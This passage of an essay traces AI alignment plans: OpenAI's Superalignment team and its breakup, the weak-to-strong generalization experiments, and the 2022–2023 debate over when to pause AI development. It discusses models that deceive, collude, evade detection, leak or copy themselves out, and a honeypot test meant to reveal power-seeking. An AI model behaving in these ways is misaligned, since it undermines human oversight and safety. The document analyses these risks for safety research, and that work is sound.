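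The third part was adversarial testing. The team would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected them. To keep this safe, Leike would give these models a harmless secret goal, such as getting someone to say a certain catchphrase. He compared it to hiring a person to break into your building and shake your hand.

### A deadline, but no slowdown

In the announcement, OpenAI called for new institutions to govern superintelligence but did not propose slowing or pausing AI development. It set itself the high standard of convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. In a footnote, it said it hoped that if it fell short of "a very high level of confidence", its findings would let the company and others "plan appropriately".

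Superalignment anticipated later plans for a late slowdown, but did not include a slowdown itself. OpenAI would wait until AI reached a certain capability and then have it do alignment research. At that point OpenAI planned to run the automated researcher on a huge scale, and it did not commit to holding anything else back. A few months earlier, it had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that slower progress would be easier to make safe. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira objected to Superalignment the month it was announced, in an opinion piece titled *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* (2023).

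Filan asked Leike what would happen if, after four years, models were capable enough to be alignment researchers but the alignment work had fallen behind. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal, and that what came next would depend on the state of the world. He asked whether OpenAI could somehow get more time and whether the approach was misguided. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

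He feared a situation in which a company has a system that is probably aligned and would earn a billion dollars a week by releasing it. Some experts are still worried, so the company waits a week, then another. The experts run tests, get inconclusive results and ask for more time, while the commercial pressure grows. Filan added that delay could also reduce safety if the system was supposed to be doing alignment research.

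Leike's answer was to get very good at measuring alignment. He thought nobody would deploy a system that everyone agreed wasn't aligned enough. Better measurement would shorten such arguments, but a company would still have to decide what to do about a rival with lower standards. It could also keep a model off the market and still use it internally to build the next one.

### How the handover would work

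Leike pictured AI taking over one type of task at a time, rather than one employee's job at a time. He divided the tasks into ordinary machine-learning work, like running experiments and reading the results, and questions particular to alignment, like which experiments are worth running. He expected others to automate the first kind for their own reasons, and saw his team's job as speeding up the second.

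In the interview, Leike gave rough dates. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher. The researcher should be mostly finished a year later. That would leave another year for it to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. The plan assumed that capable enough models would exist. The team had tried to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, but it was "just not smart enough". Leike left making models smarter to others, since many people were already working hard on it.

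Before working on superintelligence, the automated researcher would work out how to align an improved version of itself. That version would do the same for its successor, and so on, until a later version could do very different research, perhaps including mathematical proofs of safety. This is the chain of handovers from iterated amplification, except that the model would help invent the alignment methods as well as supply the training signal.

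Leike wanted at least 99% of the tasks automated, and preferably 99.9%, because the work left to people limits how much the team can produce. If people still do 1% of the work, the team can produce at most 100 times as much as before, however fast the AI is. But Leike also hoped for thousands of years of work every week. For a team of 25, even 1,000 years of work a week would be a speed-up of about 2,000 times, so people could do only about 0.05% of the work, including all the checking.

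If a paper takes 400 hours to write and four to review properly, and people review every paper, research can't speed up more than 100-fold. To go faster, the team has to trust AI reviewers or leave most papers unread. Slowing AI development would make this limit less of a problem, because the research wouldn't have to go so fast.

Leike thought a model's safety depended less on whether it was "human-level" than on its particular mix of skills. He wanted to measure how well a model helps with alignment research, and separately how well it can lie consistently, talk an engineer into leaking it, or copy itself out of the company's computers. He hoped for a model that was good at helping with alignment research and poor at the rest. Those measurements could also have been used to trigger a slowdown, but Leike discussed them only as a way to decide whether the model was safe to use.

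Leike also expected that OpenAI could accept a good deal of inefficiency. A chatbot has to compete with other companies' chatbots, but an automated alignment researcher "just has to be useful to us". OpenAI could therefore train it in a safer way that made it less capable, for example by giving it small tasks and rewarding each step. Christiano had thought that a safe system ten times less efficient than its rivals was almost certainly doomed. Leike's plan avoids that problem for the researcher itself, but the methods it invents will still have to be efficient enough for developers to use in their products, unless everyone slows down.

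Leike thought a fast takeoff, in which AI improves dramatically within weeks or months, was "reasonably likely", and that automated alignment researchers would be a good way to keep up if it happened. When Filan asked whether they would feed into recursive self-improvement, Leike replied that "it really has to", since alignment would need to improve a lot along with everything else. Earlier in the interview, he had addressed the worry that developers could use such a model to build a much more capable one soon afterwards. He said that training a large new model takes months, and that the current one can keep doing alignment research in the meantime. He also argued that if AI automated tasks equally in alignment and capabilities research, alignment would gain more because it had far fewer people to begin with.

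That last argument gets weaker as alignment's share of the compute shrinks. Once AI does most of the work in both fields, how much work gets done in each depends mainly on how many copies of the AI it can run. A company that gives alignment a fifth of its compute has one automated alignment researcher for every four doing something else, or one for every 99 if alignment gets 1%.

This made the 20% promise central to the plan, as Leike recognised. He described the strategy as turning compute into alignment, and thought 20% might be more than all other investment in alignment combined. Asked why it wasn't higher, he said OpenAI also needed a lot of compute to develop frontier models. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had or had ordered by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If the total doubled every year for four years, the promised compute would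 end up as 1.25% of it.

Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Traders on a play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of meeting the harder goal of doing so within the four years. Much of Leike's optimism came from how well training with human feedback had worked on language models, though he did not expect that method to be enough for superintelligence.

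### Weak teachers and strong students

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to experiment on, so they put a weak model in the place of the human. Each experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions. Its answers contained many mistakes.
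2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see the best it could do.

If the large model only copied its teacher, it would do no better than the teacher. If it used the flawed answers as a hint about which task to do, and then drew on its own abilities, it could do nearly as well as the copy that had learned from correct answers. Burns and colleagues expressed the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

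Share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The models did three kinds of task. They answered two-choice questions from 22 sets of language problems, on subjects such as ethics and common sense; found the best move in chess puzzles; and predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, a task known as reward modelling.

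| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language problems | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
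| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without the teacher's answers, though most of the gap remained |

Students did better than their teachers in almost every case. But the results were weakest on reward modelling, which is the task closest to everyday alignment work because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training with human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

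The chess result is a small test of the handover idea. Burns and colleagues had the smallest model teach a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. On chess this worked substantially better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. In preliminary tests it helped only slightly on the language problems and not at all on reward modelling. They judged that this method alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

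The students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to imitate the errors. On the language problems, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave this a theoretical basis. It derives limits on the student's performance that depend on the teacher's accuracy and on how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy, and it warns against training the student for too long.

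Burns and colleagues named two important ways their experiments might be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily imitate human errors, whereas the student models in the experiments were not especially good at imitating small models. The students had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, so the right answers may have been easy to elicit, but no human has written superhuman answers that a future model could be trained on.

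The experiments also didn't reproduce part of the danger that motivated them, which is that a model with its own goals might choose not to use its abilities for its supervisors. They tested whether flawed supervision can bring out abilities that a model already has, and nothing in them gave a student model a reason to withhold those abilities.

### The team breaks up

The team lasted about ten months. As a member of OpenAI's board, Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Sutskever officially left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that he urged his remaining colleagues to act with "the gravitas appropriate for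 what you're doing". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team, all speaking anonymously, told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but another said the team had faced it from the start. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

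OpenAI had also never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% of the compute every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could claim that it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, although the closure left no team to receive the remaining compute.

Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, found a more precise figure. The team had received 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's account of their findings, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. They discussed their article with Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), an episode of the Lawfare podcast.

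Their article also concerns an older promise, the Charter clause about assisting a rival that was close to AGI. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei, then at OpenAI, put preserving this clause at the top of a list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

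People disagreed about whether closing the team was bad for safety. OpenAI argued that safety work should take place throughout the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had reorganised in similar ways and given the same reason, while critics thought a separate team was the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the company's case but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by promising rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less work on making future, more powerful ones safe.

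If so, the change matters a good deal for a plan about future models, because staff who build current products can test them well but have less reason to use scarce compute on systems that don't exist yet. Kahn's sources thought that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its compute.

In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman, Wu, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had recently left OpenAI. All three people who had written OpenAI's approach two years earlier had now left, as had both leaders of Superalignment and several people who had worked on weak-to-strong generalization.

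OpenAI publicly promised a specific share of its compute and did not provide it, even though doing so would have left four-fifths for other work. A promise to slow down when AI reaches some future level would require a company to give up much more. The episode is stronger evidence about whether companies would keep such a promise than about whether the research plan was sound, since OpenAI apparently never tried the plan at the promised scale.

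### Can an AI solve alignment before anyone has aligned it?

The best-known objection to the plan is that it is circular. To do alignment research well, an AI has to be creative, make plans and understand how AI systems deceive people. Those abilities also make it dangerous, so developers would have to align it before they could use it. Filan put this to Leike and asked whether any problems would be left for such an AI to solve.

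The second part of Yudkowsky's objection was that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He later illustrated this with Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. He imagined that in 2020 it had wanted an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's forecast of AGI in 2050 was groundless and driven by social conformity, but could train the AI only on its own material, with nothing from critics like MIRI. He asked how that AI would ever learn to reply that the foundation had no idea when AGI would arrive.

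Weak-to-strong generalization is a partial answer, since student models trained on flawed answers from weaker teacher models often outperformed those teachers. But the students may have succeeded because their earlier training data already contained better answers, and in Yudkowsky's example it would not.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expected the main obstacle in practice to be the ignorance of the person giving the orders, which aligning the AI would not be enough to remove. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some of them in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it must be possible in principle. A dishonest expert would hand over something that looked right, and even an honest one might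 misunderstand what the client needed without either of them noticing.

Some readers objected that this argument would also rule out ordinary delegation, since people often successfully pay others for work they couldn't do themselves. Others said that if people can't recognise a good solution, they can't find one themselves either. Wentworth answered that people get better at judging alignment research by doing it, so the more they do themselves, the more they can safely delegate. On that view, researchers who want to hand the problem to AI later should work on its hardest parts now.

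In reply to the first part of the objection, Leike told Filan that researchers can measure which abilities arrive first as models improve. He also said that an AI can be very useful on small tasks, like suggesting an experiment to follow up a paper, without pursuing any long-term goal. Filan doubted this, since choosing the next experiment well seems to require a view of the whole problem. Leike answered that people could put the larger goal in the instructions and reward suggestions that look good to them now, without waiting years to see whether they worked. This makes the AI safer to train, but it again relies on people's judgement of what looks good.

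He defended that judgement by pointing out that choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one, and that reviewing a paper takes much less effort than writing it. But people soon notice when a phone is bad, and other scientists can try to repeat an experiment, whereas a flawed method for aligning superintelligence might appear to work until it was too late to correct it.

Christiano made the fullest reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), after Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He thought Yudkowsky was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" about how hard it is to check research, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify work than to produce it. He also rejected the idea of a threshold at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expected models to get gradually better at having ideas and spotting problems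 in them, and to help with alignment in small ways well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could do that, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

In the same piece, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also listed ways human judgement could mislead training. For example, an AI might learn to reproduce people's mistakes, or take harmful actions whose effects nobody could recognise for years. He claimed that checking research is much easier than producing it, which leaves open whether checking is easy enough.

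The disagreement is narrower for alignment research whose results people can test. For example, if an AI produces a method for detecting planted deception, people can plant some and check whether the method finds it. They can't directly test whether a method will keep working on systems far more capable than any that exist, so they have to rely on the AI's argument that it will. Leike's plan began with testable work but needed this kind of argument by the end.

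Christiano conceded that AI help "doesn't make the problem go away", because if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't clear why AI systems would. But he thought it did undercut the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to disaster, since AI would speed up alignment research as well as the arrival of more dangerous systems. However, speeding up both equally doesn't help alignment catch up. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research at the current pace, and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years and dangerous AI arrives in two and a half, so alignment still takes twice as long. But if developers use AI to double the speed of alignment research while keeping capability research at its old pace, alignment is ready in five years, just as dangerous AI arrives.

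## 2022–2023: the argument over when a slowdown would be worth most

Leike's plan had AI systems do alignment research but included no slowdown, while Hassabis had imagined a pause in which human scientists did the work. In August 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, combined AI labour and a slowdown in one plan. Over the next year people argued mainly about when to slow down, especially after an open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause immediately.

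### A careful company with months to spare

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, asked what an imaginary company called Magma should do if it expected to build world-changing AI within a year. He assumed that Magma had a lead of between six months and two years, that ordinary training would produce AI that tried to take power from humans, and that Magma could not easily tell whether its own models had that aim.

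Magma faces two risks, which Karnofsky called action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is that Magma may cause a catastrophe itself by building and using the AI carelessly. Inaction risk is that, if Magma holds back, a less careful developer may cause one a few months later. That December, Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compared the developers to people racing across a minefield in which a single mine could endanger them all.

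The lead gives Magma time to have some of its AI systems do alignment research, and Magma could share the results with competitors to make their models safer too. Other systems could patch security holes or help governments monitor one another's AI projects. Magma could not simply trust these systems, so Karnofsky wanted it to have different AIs check one another, with people settling any disputes. One AI might spot a deception by another that no human would notice, but the AIs might also collude or have disputes that people couldn't follow. If the checks worked, Magma could use its current systems to help build slightly more capable ones, but each round would bring a new risk that the checks would fail.

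Karnofsky also wanted Magma to look hard for evidence that its methods were not working. In one proposed test, Magma puts a model in a virtual world that the model could take over, and promises to spend $10 million running that world whatever the model does. Because Magma won't punish a takeover, a model seeking control has a reason to seize it and so reveal its aim. If Magma found such a problem, Karnofsky wanted it to look for better methods, warn others, and use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere, rather than train the behaviour away and carry on.

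In this plan, AI labour and delay support each other. Magma's lead gives it time for the first months of research, and AI systems help produce evidence that could persuade other developers to allow more time. Karnofsky called the risk serious but not inevitable, and thought a lot depended on how cautious Magma and its rivals were.

Karnofsky described what might happen without that caution in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published in January 2023. In this story, AI systems can do most of the work of writing papers on AI safety. But safety remains a niche, and companies give far more attention and resources to AI that designs better chips and algorithms, so capabilities advance faster than safety research. The developers lose control even though they have automated alignment researchers, because nobody uses them on a large enough scale or slows down to let safety research catch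 up.

### OpenAI's "critical junctures"

In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which contains most of the elements of a plan for a late slowdown. OpenAI expected that AI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. It thought "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, if only to give society time to adapt. It suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In the longer term, OpenAI planned to use AI to develop new alignment techniques.

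But OpenAI did not explain how anyone would recognise a critical juncture, how long a slowdown should last, or whether AI systems would do alignment research during it.

Altman had sent a draft to Nate Soares of MIRI, who later published his comments. Soares thought slowing down at critical junctures sounded nice in principle. But the plan he had heard for doing so was to keep releasing models and hope to learn something, which he didn't expect to slow a sudden jump in capability much. Altman didn't change the passage on slowing down.

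Soares also disagreed with OpenAI about how much researchers could do with existing models. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that safety and capabilities often had to advance together. Soares accepted that the two were often connected, but he thought that if capabilities stopped advancing that day, researchers would still have "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on, such as understanding what happens inside models. If so, researchers would have useful work to do during an early pause.

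### Six months, starting now

The following month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Thousands of people signed it. Later that year, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted the debate on pausing that Alexander summarised. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for the letter's proposal. Alexander thought the proposal was a compromise between other positions, and that people had signed the letter to support one of those.

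Most people in the debate thought AI companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. If it had an effect, the companies most worried about safety would be most likely to obey it, and others would catch up with them. Chips would also keep improving, which would add to the overhang.

Alexander accepted that six more months of alignment research would be beneficial. But he thought a pause starting in 2023 would waste much of that benefit, because researchers would be working with weaker models than they would have later. Preparing society for AI also requires a plan for using the time, and the letter's critics thought a fixed period was a poor substitute for one.

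### When time is worth most

In *Slowing AI*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined the timing question in more detail, listing what would be different by "crunch time", the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones would look like. Governments and companies would be more aware of the risk. Developers could also take on the "alignment tax", the extra work and resources needed to make a particular model safe, which they can't do before that model exists.

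In crunch time, more people would be competing for influence over AI and the world might be changing very fast, both of which would make things harder. Stein-Perlman concluded that time would roughly be worth more then, but that it was unclear how much more, even for a particular goal. Grace's list of arguments at AI Impacts included a weaker form of the same point, which was that if safety work done far in advance is almost useless, an early delay may do no harm but would achieve little.

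If the leading developers slow down early while others do not, they have less of a lead left for a slowdown later. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead when a six-month ban on very large training runs begins, and only the leader has enough chips for such runs. The others keep improving, so by the end of the ban the leader has only six months left for a slowdown in crunch time. Making computing power more expensive would not shrink the lead in this way, because it would slow every developer by a similar amount, and limiting the spread of research ideas would mostly slow those behind.

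Stein-Perlman thought that regulation slowing dangerous AI today would probably make similar regulation more likely in future, so slowing down now would not generally come at the expense of slowing down later. The argument for saving a slowdown for later applies mainly to measures that slow only the leaders, such as a voluntary pause by one company.

Alexander called a pause designed around this argument a "surgical pause". It would help researchers most if it began just before developers built dangerous AI. A leading developer could pause alone for as long as its lead allowed, and an agreement with others would give it more time. Alexander admitted that perhaps nobody knew when to start or how long to pause, and reported that supporters wanted to be very conservative about both. He considered the idea more an appeal to "at least try to be strategic here" than a thought-out plan.

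### A pause that depends on tests

An anonymous researcher at a major AI company tried to replace the guess about when to start with a test. The researcher compared five options:

| Option | What would happen | The researcher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Full steam ahead | Developers scale up as fast as they can, and test for safety only when it doesn't delay them | Would drastically increase the danger |
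| Iterative deployment | Developers release models, watch for harm, and then fix or withdraw them | Better, because people could notice some risks before they became catastrophic |
| Conditional pause | Developers stop when a model reaches a set level of risk in standard tests, and continue only with good evidence of safety | Much better than iterative deployment |
| Unconditional temporary pause | Governments ban models above a certain amount of computing power, and lower the limit as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build | Clearly worse than a conditional pause |
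| Unconditional permanent pause | Governments ban all progress towards AGI, including research on chips and algorithms | Tentatively the best outcome in some versions, but unrealistic |

For example, regulators could test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. They might require a pause once it could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability. To resume, the developer would have to show that the associated risks would not arise. AI companies soon began writing such conditions into voluntary commitments, which became known as responsible scaling policies.

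A conditional pause would start later than a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, so safety researchers would have better models to study. The researcher thought it would probably also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. It would be easier to introduce because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. Many people who objected to stopping at GPT-4 could still agree not to build a system that tests showed to be very dangerous.

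The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game, but did not expect the leading companies to cheat in the short term. One reason was that OpenAI would have been very unlikely to set up its Superalignment team if it didn't care about safety at all. That team apparently never received most of the computing power OpenAI had promised it, so its creation was weaker evidence of good faith than it seemed in 2023.

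This pause starts when AI becomes dangerous, which may be before or after it becomes useful for alignment research.

### How much research could a lead buy?

In May 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, estimated how much alignment research AI systems could do during a developer's lead. He made the following assumptions:

1. A cautious coalition is some number of months ahead. It keeps up its pace until going further would create a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops improving capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment.
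2. It trained its model for a year on a quarter of the world's GPUs and TPUs, the main chips for AI, as of early 2023.
3. After training, those chips can run many copies of the model at once. Together, the copies produce about 20 million tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.
4. On average, 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as a human researcher does in one second, and the model produces them safely.
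5. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second. To do one second of human research, ten copies work side by side and write ten tokens each.

At that speed, a copy writes ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so a team of ten copies works five times as fast as a person. The chips can run for 24 hours a day, while a person works for about eight, which makes the team three times as productive again. Each team therefore does 15 months of human work in one month:

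5 × 3 = 15

Finnveden calculated that the coalition would have the equivalent of 15,000 researchers working at this rate. His exact figure for the output was 23 million tokens a second. At 100 tokens for each second of human research, the copies do 230,000 seconds of research every second, which he divided by 15 to get the number of researchers.

In that division, Finnveden appears to count the longer working day in the researchers' speed but not in their total output. Each team uses 500 tokens a second, so 23 million tokens a second would be enough for about 46,000 teams. His figure is therefore about three times too low on his own assumptions. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about his fourth assumption, which he said he "more-or-less made up". If it took 1,000 tokens to match a second of human research, the coalition would get a tenth as much work.

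He then considered a later model, trained with 1,000 times as much computation in four months instead of twelve. Under the usual rule for getting the best results from training, that means a model about 32 times as large, trained on about 32 times as much data, because 32 × 32 is roughly 1,000. The coalition would need 1,000 times as many chips to train it in a year. Each token would cost 32 times as much to produce, so those chips could produce about 32 times as many tokens as before. Training it in a third of the time takes three times as many chips again, which brings the increase to nearly 100 times:

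15,000 × 100 = 1.5 million researchers

Finnveden estimated that 1.5 million AI researchers would each do 15 months of work for every month of the coalition's lead. A six-month lead would therefore give the coalition seven and a half years of work from each of them. But the coalition would need about 750 times as much computing power as all the GPUs and TPUs in the world had in early 2023. He thought the total amount of work could be 10 to 1,000 times higher if the coalition kept making its AI researchers more productive without making them more dangerous.

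### What could spoil the estimate

If alignment methods depend on human supervision, people may be too few or too slow to keep up. Finnveden imagined research AIs that invent new programming languages and write huge amounts of code in them, while a human has to judge a debate about whether one line creates a security hole. Leike's plan had the same limit, and adding more copies of the model would do little to remove it.

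A rival could also end the plan at once by stealing the model. The coalition would lose its whole lead and would mainly have helped less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. Even without theft, the coalition might have to sell access to its models to pay for training them, and rivals could learn from the products how the models were built.

The coalition would also need good reason to believe a model was safe before using it, which could rule out some models that were in fact safe. AI systems also have different strengths from people, so a fixed number of tokens would not replace a whole researcher. Finnveden expected some tasks to be much harder to automate than others. He thought the amount of work a coalition could safely hand over would depend on how much alignment research people had already done, including how well they had defined problems for the AI.

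Keeping the lead is risky. If rivals will use AI to speed up their capability research when they reach the coalition's level, the coalition has to do so first or its lead will shrink. Finnveden expected this acceleration to become very dangerous at some point, and the coalition would then have to slow down or pause. He thought superintelligence would be only months or years away once AI could speed up alignment research more than threefold.

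He thought automated research could plausibly save an otherwise hopeless situation, but called a world that had to rely on it under a short deadline "very scary". It would be much safer for developers to slow down together, with many people watching the AI systems and plenty of time to stop if something looked wrong. Success might depend less on how much alignment work people had done in advance than on whether the main developers were willing and able to slow down near the end. Agreements and precedents from earlier years could make that easier.

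### Would anyone know when to stop?

A reader asked Karnofsky how a careful company would know when to stop capability research and move its resources to safety. The reader worried more that every company would believe it was the careful one and use this to justify continuing. Karnofsky agreed this was a concern. He thought people who constantly considered the risks should in theory be able to choose a reasonable moment, but that in practice making a pause more likely would take a lot of work beforehand.

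His story about stumbling into catastrophe shows how the warning signs could disappear. AI systems fake data and steal money, so companies train them not to, and the number of known incidents falls sharply. One employee wants to build a much larger model because the chart of incidents looks so good. Another worries that the models have only become more patient and better at avoiding detection. If a slowdown depends on a certain number of bad incidents, this company will never reach that number, even if its models are becoming more dangerous.

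Tests of what a model can do avoid part of this problem, because they do not require the model to misbehave on its own. The anonymous researcher suggested setting the threshold low enough that developers would almost certainly stop in time. But a lower threshold means an earlier pause, with weaker models to study and less useful AI labour, which removes some of the advantage of waiting.

A company may also recognise the right moment and choose not to stop. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Rob Wiblin he rejected the common view that all AI developers wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, some companies will not slow down even when their rivals promise to, because they want to go fast.

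### Spending a lead to the last day

In Alexander's example, the West is two years ahead of China and the ideal pause lasts 1.9999 years. One reader called this "bonkers", saying that governments had not yet joined the race and that the companies in it could not simply act as two teams called "the West" and "China". The reader's more important objection was that nobody would gain anything by being the first to build an AI that could kill everyone. The reader thought a pause should last at least as long as it took to make the AI safe.

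Alexander's example was simple, and supporters of a surgical pause wanted a generous margin for error. They would need one, because a developer could lose its lead overnight to theft or overestimate it. If a developer believes it is 24 months ahead but is only 18 months ahead, a 23-month pause will leave it five months behind.

Even with a larger margin, the lead could run out before the AI is safe. The surgical pause would end at that point, since its supporters would rather have the more careful developer build dangerous AI than let its rivals build it. The reader would keep holding back and use diplomacy and pressure to stop everyone else. The choice depends on how much safer the careful developer's AI would be and how likely an agreement is.

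### Overhang, and pauses that never end

Belrose argued that pausing would probably make things worse. She expected illegal projects to appear in the countries that paused, and the researchers who cared least about safety to join projects elsewhere, perhaps by working remotely. As countries outside the agreement caught up, political pressure to end the pause quickly would grow, making it hard to resume development gradually.

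Belrose also thought a pause would hurt alignment research. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. Belrose considered much of that work useless or misleading, and expected a pause to bring back the same conditions. One reader replied that both approaches could fail, so MIRI's failures did not show that newer methods were succeeding. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a pause on building stronger ones, as long as the rules allowed it.

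The anonymous researcher partly agreed about overhang but thought it was a smaller problem for a conditional pause, which would come later, when progress had slowed. Stein-Perlman gave a reason to expect a smaller jump after a later pause. In April 2023, the computing power for a language model's final training run cost around $40 million, while big technology companies were worth about $1 trillion, so they could have spent far more after a pause. He expected their spending to grow a lot over the next few years, which would leave less room for a sudden increase.

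Belrose thought even a successful worldwide pause would be too dangerous. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1% to 2%, and the chance of tyranny at around 30% to 40% if a global pause succeeded. By those estimates, a pause would not be worth it even if it eliminated the alignment risk. David Manheim, who supported international regulation, replied that the treaties limiting nuclear weapons had done some good without producing a world government. Alexander thought fears of a world dictatorship were silly because a treaty was much more likely to fail or never be signed.

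Matthew Barnett worried that people who wanted a short pause might not be able to end it. His example was the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which began as temporary and became permanent. Regulators had also become so strict about nuclear power that construction of new plants in the United States nearly stopped for decades. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would eventually collapse and release a large overhang, or require increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain. He was more open to a licensing system.

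The anonymous researcher agreed that a permanent pause would need something like a global police state if chips and algorithms kept improving, but suggested that governments could also ban research on chips and algorithms. Manheim came to accept that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe governments would keep a policy after everyone agreed it no longer served a purpose.

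Alexander, too, wanted any pause to be short. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. But he also thought that without AI, humanity had a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within 100 years, most likely because of engineered diseases. He thought a carefully timed pause could greatly reduce the risk from AI without adding much to these other risks, but a very long one might not.

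Barnett's objection is strongest against a pause imposed by governments. A company that pauses alone can resume at any time, and competition gives it a reason to, so its pause is more likely to be too short than permanent.

### The case for pausing at once

Some people who wanted to stop immediately did not think there was a lead worth saving. Rob Bensinger, who defended a total stop in the debate, thought humanity would almost certainly die if anyone built smarter-than-human AI in the near future. On that view, a careful company's lead has little value, because the company would use it to reach the same disaster first. The anonymous researcher strongly disagreed with this premise, and so gave much more weight to keeping careful developers in front.

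Another critic accepted that slowing down now would let smaller developers catch up, but thought this was much less bad than waiting until a leaked model could help someone cause a huge engineered pandemic. The critic also objected that AI companies wanted to wait for tests to show danger, when most industries must first show that their products are safe. Many people at those companies expected very powerful AI within five years, yet discussed a slowdown as something for the distant future.

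Manheim worried about how long agreements take. Climate treaties can take a decade or more to negotiate. Nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to begin and another three or four to finish. Governments that waited for a dangerous model before starting talks would probably be too late, so he wanted them to start monitoring large computing clusters immediately and work towards an international system.

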